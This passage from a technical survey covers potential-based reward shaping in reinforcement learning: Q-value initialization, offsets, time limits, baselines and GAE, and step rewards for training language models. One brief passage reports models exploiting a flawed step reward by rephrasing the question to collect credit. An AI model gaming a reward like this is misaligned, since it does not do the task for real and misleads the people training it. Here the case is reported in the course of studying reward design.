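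The method adds the change in this function to the cost of each step, which is potential-based shaping for an undiscounted task, and trains with a discount factor below 1. An approximate function is enough if it is close to a true one. With a function based on a very crude model, a four-legged robot needed five minutes of real data to learn to follow commands precisely. For a cart that has to swing up a pole, the function was a value function learned in simulation, and the controller needed a single ten-second recording from the real system.

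*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) applies HuRL's idea to offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Cheng and colleagues' analysis doesn't carry over, because the bias in it depends on h in all the states the new policy would visit, and the recordings may not include them. Geng and colleagues prove a version that depends only on recorded states.

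The heuristic is the return that followed each recorded state. It gets more weight in trajectories with high returns, where the recorded behaviour was probably close to optimal. The weight was never more than 0.1, which corresponds to a λ of at least 0.9 in HuRL. Across four learning algorithms and 27 datasets, using the heuristic raised scores by 9% on average.

They also tested the lower discount factor without the heuristic. With an algorithm called CQL, this raised scores by 4%, compared with 11% to 16% for the full method. With another algorithm, IQL, it lowered scores by 4% to 7%, while the full method raised them by 6% to 9%. They explain that discounting more heavily without compensating for it makes every estimated value too low, even when the recordings come from an expert.

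Other recent work also finds little benefit in lowering the discount factor alone. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) varied the discount factor in a windy grid world beside a cliff. Lower values made a longer route away from the cliff optimal but did not speed up learning. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that a method that learns only from segments of H steps discards the information in the rest of the episode. A heuristic can restore only the part of that information that it contains.

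An agent can also learn from short horizons while still choosing its actions for the long-term return. *Short-to-Long* (2026) trains a chain of four learners with different horizons and passes on what the short-horizon ones learn about which features of a state matter. This method needs no heuristic, and it improved results in Atari games and continuous control.

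## Why do initial values, offset and scale matter so much in Q-learning?

In Laud's grid experiment, using V* as the potential made Q-learning much faster even though the discount factor didn't change, so a potential must also help in some way other than shortening the discount horizon. In Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates. Those estimates largely determine which actions it tries.

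### Shaping is equivalent to a different starting table

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. Agent A receives shaped rewards and starts with some table of estimates Q(s, a). Agent B receives only the original rewards and starts with Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Both go through the same sequence of states, actions and original rewards.

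An update moves an estimate by α times an error, which is the difference between the update's target and the old estimate. For agent A, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As long as B's table equals A's plus Φ, the error for agent B is

r + γ × the largest [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can come out of "the largest", and the two errors are then identical. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and B's table still equals A's plus Φ. The tables differ by Φ at the start, so they differ by Φ for ever. (At a terminal state both agents use a value of zero, which again requires a potential of zero there.)

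The agents also behave alike under most rules for choosing actions, because these rules depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, and Φ(s) raises them all equally. Such rules include always taking the best-rated action, taking it except for occasional random actions, and the common "softmax" rule, which favours higher-rated actions without excluding the others.

A fixed potential therefore acts only as a starting guess, and the shaping rewards that arrive later in training add nothing that agent B didn't have in its table from the beginning. In the corridor, shaping with V* and starting from zero is the same as ordinary Q-learning that starts with V*(s) for both actions. The initial estimates for "toward" are correct, and those for "away" are too high by exactly the action gap. Wiewiora recommends putting the potential in the table instead of using shaping rewards in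 such tasks.

### Where the equivalence ends

This equivalence requires both agents to see the same samples. In ordinary Q-learning, agents that choose actions by the same rule are equally likely to take each next action, and so equally likely to produce any given sequence of samples. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the requirement unrealistically strict. That objection is too strong for ordinary Q-learning, but more reasonable for algorithms that depend on the absolute size of the estimates. The paper's variant of Q-learning, for example, caps value estimates at a fixed maximum, and the cap can affect one agent but not the other.

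A potential that changes during training also breaks the equivalence, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Suppose the potential of a state rises by 1 after training begins, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. When the shaped agent next steps into that state, its estimate for the action it took rises by 0.09 more than agent B's does. Its estimates for the other actions don't get this increase, so the agents may now prefer different actions. No starting table can reproduce this, because it is set before the potential changes.

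The potential can change during training without changing the best policy, as long as each shaping reward uses the potentials that the two states had when the agent visited them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential throughout training. But Müller and Kudenko warn that estimates learned under the old potential may be too high or too low for the agent to make good use of the new one.

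A neural network's starting estimates come from random weights, and unlike in a table, every update can change the estimates for states the agent has never visited. Training the network to output Φ at the start is therefore not equivalent to shaping. Permanently adding Φ to the network's output is equivalent, because it produces the same errors and weight changes as shaped rewards. Wiewiora leaves the case of continuous states open, but notes that a potential could help there by distinguishing states that the agent's representation does not.

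### Even V* needs the right starting values

If a potential is only an addition to the starting table, its effect depends on what it is added to. Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent walks from one corner to the opposite one and gets a reward only at the goal, and the potential is exactly V*. They varied only the value at which all the estimates start:

- From 1 or −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps.
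- From 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become steady.
- From slightly below 0, it converged quickly and stayed steady.

The paper prints the last starting value as 0.01, but −0.01 fits its argument. It describes this start as pessimistic about optimal actions, whose correct value after shaping with V* is 0, so a pessimistic start must be below 0.

To illustrate the problem in the corridor, the table gives the target of the first update at distance 5, with V* as the potential and γ = 0.9.

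| All estimates start at | Target for "toward" | Target for "away" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.834 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.066 |
| −0.01 | −0.009 | −0.075 |
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.966 |

"Toward" has the higher target by the same margin in every row. But an agent that has tried only one of the actions compares its estimate for that action with the initial value of the other.

From an initial value of 1, both targets are lower than the starting value, so any action the agent tries looks worse than an untried one. The agent keeps switching between actions and has to try each many times. From −1, both targets are higher, so the agent sticks with whichever action it tries first. If that is "away", repeating it raises the estimate to about −0.656, and only random exploration will make the agent try "toward". From 0, the agent rejects "away" after one try, but trying a good action doesn't make it look better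 than an untried one. From −0.01, one try of either action is enough to rank them correctly.

Poor initial values can exponentially increase the number of episodes Q-learning needs. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* gives an example in which the agent descends a binary tree with H levels, and only one of the bottom states has a reward. The potential equals V* everywhere except at the starting state, so picking the best immediate shaped reward is optimal. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H if the estimates start at 0, but is at least about 2^(H − 2) if they start at −1, or over 260,000 for 20 levels.

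### Why a planner can ignore the constant

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state does not affect how a planner with a model chooses between plans that stop before the end of the episode, because all their scores change by the same amount. By Wiewiora's theorem, adding a constant to every starting value is equivalent to this shift, yet doing so determined whether Müller and Kudenko's agents converged.

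A planner works out the consequences of every action before comparing them, but a Q-learning agent has to compare actions it has tried with actions it hasn't, and the constant affects that comparison. The constant stops mattering once the agent has tried everything often enough, but this can take a very long time.

If every estimate is too high by the same amount, each update removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error, because the target that replaces part of the old estimate depends on the next state's estimate, which is also too high. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the settings of Müller and Kudenko's later grid experiments, that fraction is half a percent, so halving the error takes about 138 updates of every estimate. A 25-by-25 grid with four actions has about 2,500 estimates, so even perfectly even exploration would need around 345,000 steps to halve the error, which helps explain why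 100,000 steps were too few. Estimates near the goal improve faster, because the value of the goal itself is fixed at zero.

### When does the first update point the right way?

Müller and Kudenko turn this into a set of conditions. Let all estimates start at q, and let r be the reward for an ordinary step. The first update raises an estimate if its target is above q:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γq > q

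or, after moving γq to the other side,

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)q

This should be true for steps to a state with a higher potential and false for all other steps. A greedy agent would then repeat the good steps and avoid the bad ones after trying each once.

If r and q are both zero, the condition depends only on the sign of the shaping reward. Otherwise the designer can restore this by adding a constant b to the shaped reward of every ordinary step. The way to do so without changing the best policy is to add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, because

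γ × b/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b

Choosing b = (1 − γ)q − r cancels both r and q, which leaves the condition γΦ(s′) > Φ(s).

Because of the equivalence with starting tables, the shifted potential gives the agent the same effective starting table, Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), whatever the value of q. The second term is the return from receiving the ordinary reward forever. The agent in effect starts out expecting only ordinary steps, and Φ ranks the states relative to that expectation.

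Rescaling the potential can't have the same effect. Suppose the potential ranges from 0 to 1, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 for other steps, and γ is 0.95. If the estimates start at −1, the shaped reward for an action that leaves the agent where it is should be less than −0.05. In a state with potential 0, that reward is 0 at every scale. If the estimates start at 1, the shaped reward for good steps must be more than 0.05, which may be possible with a larger scale. But the agent then expects more than 1 in the states next to the goal, so its first visit to the goal gives less than it expects. The planning agent with a potential of twice V* had a similar problem.

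The step into the goal limits the scale in general. The goal has no later value, so entering it raises the estimate only if the goal's reward is greater than Φ(s) + q. Reaching any other terminal state should lower the estimate, so Φ(s) + q must also be greater than the reward for that step. In a task that pays 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the potentials of states from which an episode can end must therefore fit within a range of 1. (Müller and Kudenko's version of these two conditions has (1 − γ)q in place of q, which treats the terminal state as if it also had a starting estimate of q.)

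The offset must also not apply to terminal states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains an agent to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs, treats a constant added to the reward as a constant potential. The two are equivalent only until the episode ends. If we add 0.2 to every reward in the corridor, wandering forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is more than the agent can get by walking to the goal. A constant potential of −2 also adds 0.2 to each step before the last, but the last step adds 2 because the goal's potential stays at zero. Walking to the goal is then still the best policy.

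### Tests of the offset

Müller and Kudenko first tested the offset on a grid using ordinary Q-learning, initial values of −1, 0 and 1, and a potential based on the distance to the goal. They cut episodes off after 250 steps and trained for 250,000 steps, with five runs per setting.

When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the agent converged for each starting value with the b that the formula recommends and with no other b tested. The successful values of b were −0.05, 0 and 0.05. By Wiewiora's theorem, these three combinations of starting value and b are equivalent because they have the same effective starting table.

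In a second version, every step gave a reward of −1. Again only the recommended b helped, but the runs either converged very quickly or not at all. The recommended b is about 1 here, which lowers every potential by about 20. When an episode ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent receives about 20, even if time simply ran out. Some runs got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

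The other two tests used deep Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. The networks' starting estimates were mostly between −1 and 1, which would change the recommended b by at most 0.01, so Müller and Kudenko considered only the reward.

In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and gets a reward of 1 for every step until it fails. The potential was higher the more upright the pole was. The formula gives b = −1. Every tested value of b at or below zero gave faster learning and a better policy than no shaping, and the exact value made little difference. With positive values the agent learned almost nothing, probably because a positive b lowers the potentials, so the agent receives a large reward when the pole falls (about 100 with b = 1).

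In Mountain Car, the reward was −1 per step and the potential was the car's speed. Speed is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down every time it changes direction. The formula gives b = 1. Only b = 1 and b = 0 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies. With b = 1, the only reward for an ordinary step is the change in potential, and the reward for reaching the goal is 100 higher than before. Unlike on the grid, the results varied little between runs.

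These experiments support the theory best for tabular Q-learning. With neural networks, they confirm which direction the offset should go, but only Mountain Car gives any evidence that the recommended size is right.

### Small improvements can earn a penalty

Even with the right offset, some steps in the right direction can lower the agent's estimate. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so if potentials are positive, a step to a slightly better state pays less than zero unless the potential rises by more than

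(1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s)

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50 in the current state, the agent receives a penalty unless the next state's potential is at least 0.505 higher.

Negative potentials have the opposite fault, because they reward small steps in the wrong direction. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the agent is 200 steps away. With γ = 0.99, a step toward the goal earns a shaping reward of 2.99, but a step away also earns 1.01. The step toward the goal still earns more, so a planner or an agent that has tried both is not misled. But if the estimates start at zero and the agent steps away first, stepping away looks better than the untried step toward the goal.

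In both cases the error grows with the magnitude of the potential. Positive potentials that rise toward the goal therefore cause the largest errors near the goal, and negative distances cause the largest errors far from it. (The text of Müller and Kudenko's paper has these locations reversed, which contradicts the paper's own inequality for positive potentials.) Shifting the potential changes where the error is large but doesn't eliminate it, because the error is zero only where the potential is zero.

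If the only reward is at the goal and moves are deterministic, using V* as the potential gives a shaping reward of exactly zero for each optimal step. A potential that grows faster than V* toward the goal gives a positive reward for every step in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko therefore scale the original potential to run from 0 to 1 and raise a fixed base to that power. On a 25-by-25 grid the longest route has 48 steps, so each step toward the goal multiplies the new potential by the 48th root of the base. With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward is positive only if this factor is greater than 1/0.95, which requires a base above about 11.7. They used 32 in all their experiments and found that larger bases made no difference.

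### Episodes that run out of time

When a time limit ends an episode, Grześ's rule sets the potential of the state where the agent stops to zero, so that the term γᴺΦ(final state) doesn't remain in the return. The same state keeps its ordinary potential whenever the agent passes through it without stopping.

This repairs the return but can make a single reward misleading. In the corridor with V* as the potential, suppose an episode starts at distance 5 and stops after three steps. The third step, from distance 3 to distance 2, would normally give a reward of 0, but under Grześ's rule it gives −0.81 because the potential drops to zero. Unless the state includes the time remaining, the agent can't tell these two cases apart and learns that a good step is sometimes bad. With a large negative offset, the same rule rewards the agent for running out of time, as in the second grid test.

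If the time limit is used only to make training convenient, Q-learning can avoid both problems. Wiewiora's proof holds for any sequence of steps, including one interrupted by resets. So the last update before the cut-off can include the estimated value of the next state, like every other update, and the potential can keep its ordinary value. Grześ's rule is needed when the algorithm adds up complete returns or treats the cut-off as a real ending.

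Canonaco and colleagues ask when the leftover term is harmless even without a correction. They prove that in tasks with a single goal, it does not change the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the time limit. Their proof assumes that the potential is highest at the goal. The reason is simple if the goal pays 1 and all other steps pay 0. Arriving at step n then gives an original return of γⁿ⁻¹ and a leftover of γⁿΦ(goal), so the total is

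γⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + γΦ(goal))

The leftover term multiplies every such policy's return by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as that factor is positive.

The result does not extend to policies that only sometimes arrive in time. Suppose the goal has a potential of 5, the state next to it has a potential of 4.5, and there is no discounting. A risky route reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with potential 0, so its return plus leftover potential averages 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3. Waiting next to the goal until time runs out scores higher, at 4.5, although its original return is zero.

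For tasks without a single goal, Canonaco and colleagues require a minimum episode length. Their formula gives 528 steps when the potential is at most 100, and 697 steps if a large positive offset raises that maximum to 1,000.

In an eight-room maze with episodes of at most 70 steps, the uncorrected version did better than an earlier method that trains a second agent to remove the effect of the leftover term.

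## What does a potential do in policy-gradient training, including that of language models?

In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a potential mainly changes how noisy the policy updates are, whereas in Q-learning it changes the values the agent starts from.

### Shaping subtracts a baseline

The policy in policy-gradient methods is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. After an episode, the algorithm shifts the parameters to make each action taken more likely, in proportion to a weight, or less likely if the weight is negative. The simplest useful weight is the return-to-go, the discounted sum of rewards from that action to the end of the episode. On average these shifts raise the policy's expected return, but each one is noisy because the return-to-go depends on every chance event and choice in the rest of the episode.

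Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) list several weights that give the same average shift in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. One of them is the return-to-go minus a baseline, which is a number b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. The baseline has no effect on average because the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. With π(a|s) for the probability of action a and ∇ for the direction of change in the parameters, the baseline contributes

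the sum over actions of π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇(the sum of π(a|s)) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

Shaping has exactly this form. From any step onward the potentials cancel as they do over a whole episode, so if the final potential is zero,

shaped return-to-go = original return-to-go − Φ(s)

Canonaco and colleagues state as a proposition that, in the policy gradient, shaping with Φ is equivalent to using Φ as the baseline. They point out that, unlike most baselines, Φ doesn't have to come from the agent's own data. They also conclude that a potential close to the value function should reduce the experience needed by reducing noise. Their experiments don't test this, since they use only Q-learning and deep Q-learning.

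### The best baseline is the current policy's value

Schulman and colleagues note that the noise is almost as low as possible when the weight is the advantage under the *current* policy, so the baseline should be the current policy's value. Actions that turn out better than the policy's usual behaviour then become more likely, and the rest less likely.

Early in training, this value can be far from V*. In the five-state corridor, suppose one number per state sets the odds of stepping toward the goal. If the odds start even, each step toward the goal adds half the weight to its state's number, and each step away subtracts half the weight. The table gives the average shift per visit, which no baseline can change, and the standard deviation of the shift with each of three potentials.

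| Distance | Average shift | Noise with no potential | With the policy's own value | With V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.368 | 0.111 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.092 | 0.258 |

At distances 3 and 5, using V* as the potential is worse than using none. At distance 5, the agent needs about four times as many visits with V* as without shaping to estimate the shift equally well, and about eight times as many as with its own value as the potential. V* is 0.656 there, while an agent that moves at random can expect only 0.174. In this example, a positive potential adds noise wherever it is more than twice the policy's own value. As the policy improves, its value approaches V*, and V* stops adding noise.

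V* suits an agent with a very short horizon, and the current policy's value suits one that uses full returns. The earlier case for V* was that it turns each expected reward into the advantage. But the return-to-go also adds up the advantages of all later steps, so every later mistake lowers the weight on an action. If the agent instead weights each action by its immediate shaped reward alone, V* gives an average shift of 0.016 at distance 5, with a standard deviation of 0.016.

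### Most agents already shape their own rewards

PPO and similar algorithms train a critic to estimate the current policy's value V, and they usually convert its estimates into weights by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the critic's one-step error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the shaped reward with V as the potential. The weight of an action is the sum of this error and all later ones, discounted by γλ:

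δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Schulman and colleagues describe the method as reward shaping followed by a steeper discount. HuRL combines the same two steps, using a heuristic supplied by the designer as the potential.

With λ = 1, the weight is the return-to-go minus V(s), so the critic is only a baseline and its mistakes can't change the average shift. With λ = 0, the weight is just the immediate error, which is much less noisy but correct on average only if the critic is accurate. For an exact critic, the later errors average zero whatever the agent did first, so dropping them doesn't change the average shift. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ is much lower than the best γ. They say this is likely because a low λ adds little bias when the critic is reasonably accurate, while a lower γ adds bias however good the critic is.

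A designer's potential therefore comes on top of one that the agent already has. Suppose the critic adapts to the shaped rewards by lowering its estimate for each state by exactly Φ(s). Its one-step error is then

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the same as before. Every weight is also the same, for any λ, so the designer's potential has no effect on the policy once the critic has absorbed it.

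A potential can still help while the critic is learning. With shaping, the critic has to learn V − Φ instead of V, which is easier if Φ is close to V or supplies something the network would be slow to learn. Shaping can also make the critic's task harder. For the random policy in the corridor, a critic that starts near zero has to reach 0.174 at distance 5 without shaping, but −0.482 with V* as the potential.

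### A trading game with a known V*

Wong and Campajola (2026) tested an exact V* with PPO in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*. The agent plays a broker who fills clients' orders and trades in the open market to manage the resulting inventory. One client has private information about prices. The broker chooses how fast to trade at each of an episode's 5,000 steps. The game has a known mathematical solution, so they could calculate the best trading rate and V* in every state.

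When some clients' orders arrived at random, PPO without shaping had an average payoff of about −7.1 in one set of runs and −5.8 in another, well below the known solution's 0.13. The networks were probably large enough, since networks of the same shape could copy the solution in a simpler version of the game.

With V* as the potential, the average shaped reward is zero at the best trading rate and falls with the square of the distance from it. Wong and Campajola trained five pairs of agents, one with this potential and one without, using the same initial weights, market conditions and settings within each pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14) and improved it in three of the five pairs. It also increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%. The original reward depends only on the state and the action, while the shaped reward also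 depends on the next state, which is random.

Five pairs are enough to detect only a large effect. The interval includes effects ranging from increasing the shortfall by more than two-thirds to removing it completely, so the experiment doesn't show that V* is useless. The interval also implies that the gain varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 5.3, so reliably detecting a true gain of 1.57 would take roughly 90 pairs. Three successes out of five is also consistent with chance. But five runs were enough to detect the effect in another of Wong and Campajola's tests, which multiplied all rewards by 100. The payoff fell in every run, by 29 on average, with an interval from 25 to 34.

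They also examined the critics of agents trained without shaping. In each of 120 states, they compared two trading rates, one slightly above the agent's choice and one slightly below. Ranking the two by immediate reward and the critic's value for the next state identified the better rate 51.7% of the time, and 49.3% of the time in the 71 states where simulations showed a clear difference. Yet the critics' estimates explained about 93% of the variation in returns between states. The two rates differ by 20 units, which changes the broker's inventory by only 0.004 in a single step. A critic can therefore estimate the values of states accurately and still have errors much larger than the difference in value between two actions.

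Shaping with V* should help with this problem, because the average shaped reward ranks the two rates correctly within one step. But Wong and Campajola used no discounting and λ = 0.99, so each weight also included noise from about 100 later steps. Their experiment tests V* with a long horizon, and V* may do better with a short one.

### Rewarding a language model for progress

We can also treat a language model solving a problem as an agent. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or the next reasoning step. The reward usually comes at the end, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a partial solution is the chance that a given policy will complete it correctly.

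This chance of success is a natural potential. Suppose the first step raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5, which earns 0.2. The second lowers it to 0.4, which loses 0.1, and the third completes a correct answer, which earns 0.6. The total is 0.7, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.3.

The total differs from the final reward only by the starting chance, so it gives the model no new information. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method without a critic, samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and gives every token in an answer the same weight. Because all the answers start from the same problem, adding the step rewards lowers every answer's total by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the change. Step rewards of this kind can help only if the algorithm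 gives different steps different weights.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal reward for steps. This works because the rewards form a telescoping sum, so their total ranks solutions by outcome whichever policy's chances of success the designer uses. If a step instead earns the chance of success itself, rather than the change in it, a model can collect 0.9 repeatedly for steps that add nothing to a promising solution. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observed this in the experiments for *Rewarding Progress*, where some models trained this way learned only to rephrase the question.

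Jia and colleagues also prove that learning from outcomes alone is no harder statistically than learning from rewards for individual steps, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. They infer that any advantage of step rewards in practice comes from limitations of the algorithms. The polynomial factor can still be large, since in their bound the data needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps.

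### Whose chance of success?

Setlur and colleagues define the reward by the chances of success of a policy they call the prover. Their method weights each step by its action value under the model being trained, plus a multiple of the prover's advantage for that step alone. The choice of prover matters because this second term has a horizon of one step. If the method also added the prover's advantages for all later steps, the choice would make no difference, since the sum would always be the outcome minus a baseline.

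If the prover is the model itself, the step rewards add nothing, because the average update points in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. A very weak prover fails from almost any step and a very strong one succeeds from almost any step, so in both cases the prover's chance of success barely changes between steps.

Setlur and colleagues therefore consider provers that make K attempts and keep the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table shows the reward a step would receive if it raised p from 0.1 to 0.2.

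| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

When they used such rewards to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32. According to their theory, a good prover's advantages should differ strongly between the steps the model is likely to take, and shouldn't conflict too much with the model's own advantages. The second condition is necessary because the guarantee of policy invariance covers only totals, so it doesn't hold when one step's change is considered alone.

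They trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Compared with outcome rewards alone, step rewards raised accuracy by over 6% and reached a given accuracy with five to six times less experience. Earlier automated step rewards had gained only 1% to 2%. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for both models, although each model soon became stronger than its prover. (The method also has costs of its own, because a separate network has to learn to predict the prover's advantages from sampled solutions.)

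Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict part of this in *VinePPO*, because their method benefits from using the model's own chance of success. They found that PPO's critics barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative steps in mathematics problems, much like the critics in the trading game. They then replaced the critic's estimate at each step with the share of correct answers the current model gets when it completes the solution several times from there. This is easy for text, since the model can restart from any point in a solution.

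With everything else the same, this method beat PPO on two sets of mathematics problems with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It reached the best accuracy of competing methods in as little as a third of the time, even including the time spent generating the extra completions. The two findings are compatible because the model's own chance of success doesn't change the average update, but measuring it well can make each update much less noisy.

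### Results for agents that search

Some language models run several searches before answering a question, and many recent methods reward each search with the resulting change in an estimated chance of success. The estimate can be the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a second model answers the question from the evidence gathered so far, and the reward for each search is the change in the score of the second model's answer.

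In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) compare several methods on seven sets of questions. GRPO and IGPO use the correct answers during training. GRPO rewards only the outcome, while IGPO also rewards each search for raising the probability of the correct answer. EMPO and Hu and colleagues' own method do not use correct answers. EMPO favours answers that the model gives often. Hu and colleagues' method groups sampled answers by meaning and rewards a search for raising the probability of the answer the model eventually gives. This reward is larger when that answer is common and the search results support it.

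| Method | Correct answers used? | Rewards for each search? | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | No | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| IGPO | Yes | Yes | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| EMPO | No | No | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | No | Yes | 36.0% | 38.8% |

The clearest comparison is between GRPO and IGPO, where step rewards improved results by 1.3 points with the larger model but not at all with the smaller one. Such differences are hard to tell from noise because there is only one figure per setting.

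Hu and colleagues also tested the smaller model after adding up each answer's step rewards and spreading the total over all the answer's tokens. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.1%, close to the 34.6% they got with no step rewards. This fits the argument that step rewards work by giving steps different weights. But the experiment isn't a pure test of shaping, because the potential depends on the answer the model has yet to give and so isn't a function of the state.

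*IG-Search* (2026) reports a similar gain with a model of 3 billion parameters. Step rewards gave an average accuracy of 43.0%, 1.6 points above the best method that rewards only whole attempts, and added about 6.4% to the time per training step. Step rewards also help when every attempt at a question fails. The outcome rewards are then all equal, so they give GRPO no training signal, but some searches may still have made the correct answer more probable.

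### Results for mathematical proofs

A proof in Lean consists of commands called tactics, and Lean can report the first one that contains an error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses these reports to reward each tactic. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average success rate from these scores and adds the result to GRPO's usual weight, but only at the first token of each tactic.

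The table shows how many problems from the MiniF2F and ProofNet collections a 7-billion-parameter model could prove within 32 or 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Outcome rewards only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
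| With tactic rewards added up to the end of the proof | 55.3% | 57.5% | 18.1% | 18.6% |

Tactic rewards improved scores by 1.2 to 1.4 points over outcome rewards in three of the four columns and did not improve them in the last. Summing these rewards over later tactics removed all of the gain on MiniF2F, but less than half of the gain on ProofNet with 32 attempts.

These results are only indirect evidence about potentials. The experiments never estimate the paper's ideal potential, which is the chance that a partial proof will end up valid and which drops to zero at the first error. The paper shows that the scores along any one proof can be written as differences in some potential, as any list of numbers can. But the same tactic after the same partial proof scores 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails, so no single potential for partial proofs produces these scores.

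Unlike the actual chance of success, the fixed scores also don't distinguish useful tactics from valid but useless ones. In one failed proof, the model wrote a series of valid tactics that didn't help solve the problem, then one that caused an error. The earlier tactics received the same mild penalty as if they had brought the proof closer to completion.

### Keeping the final potential on purpose

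*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the final potential must also be zero when a language model acts over several turns. *Tev* (2026) deliberately breaks this rule when training agents for long computer tasks. Its potential measures how much of the task the agent's files complete, from 0 to 1. The agent's total reward includes a multiple of the final potential, so unfinished work earns partial credit. If the final potential were zero, the step rewards would add the same amount to every attempt's total and so have no effect on GRPO's updates.

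This changes the goal of training. A successful attempt always earns more than a failed one, but a policy that succeeds more often can still have a lower average reward. Suppose the multiple is 0.5. A policy that succeeds in 30% of attempts and achieves nothing in the rest averages 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. A policy that never succeeds, because it always completes the files but never submits them, averages 0.5.

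## Should an imperfect potential overestimate or underestimate?

A designer who can't compute V* may still be able to choose whether the potential overestimates or underestimates it. The results so far favour underestimating. The improvable heuristics that limited HuRL's bias never exceed V*, and in the corridor a potential of twice V* was worse for a planner than no potential. Theorists who study exploration usually require a potential that never falls below V*, but their algorithms use the potential for a different purpose, so the two recommendations don't really conflict.

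### The parallel with A* search

The requirement that estimates be optimistic is older than reward shaping. A* ("A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network of places. Its heuristic, h(n), estimates the remaining distance from place n to the goal. A* keeps a list of places it knows how to reach and repeatedly removes the one with the smallest g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the length of the shortest route to n found so far. It stops when it removes the goal. Dijkstra's algorithm does the same with g(n) alone.

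A* is in fact Dijkstra's algorithm with adjusted costs. Replace the cost c of going from u to v with

c − h(u) + h(v)

The adjusted costs along a route from the start to n sum to g(n) + h(n) − h(start), because the intermediate h terms cancel. Since h(start) is the same for every route, picking the smallest total adjusted cost is the same as picking the smallest g(n) + h(n). Adjusting costs this way is potential-based shaping without discounting. If every reward is minus the cost and the potential is −h, the shaped reward is minus the adjusted cost.

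A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, and A* then always finds the cheapest route. A heuristic is consistent if it is zero at the goal and h(u) ≤ c + h(v) for every connection. No adjusted cost is then negative, which is what Dijkstra's algorithm requires. Every consistent heuristic is admissible. (With one that is admissible but not consistent, A* may have to process some places more than once.)

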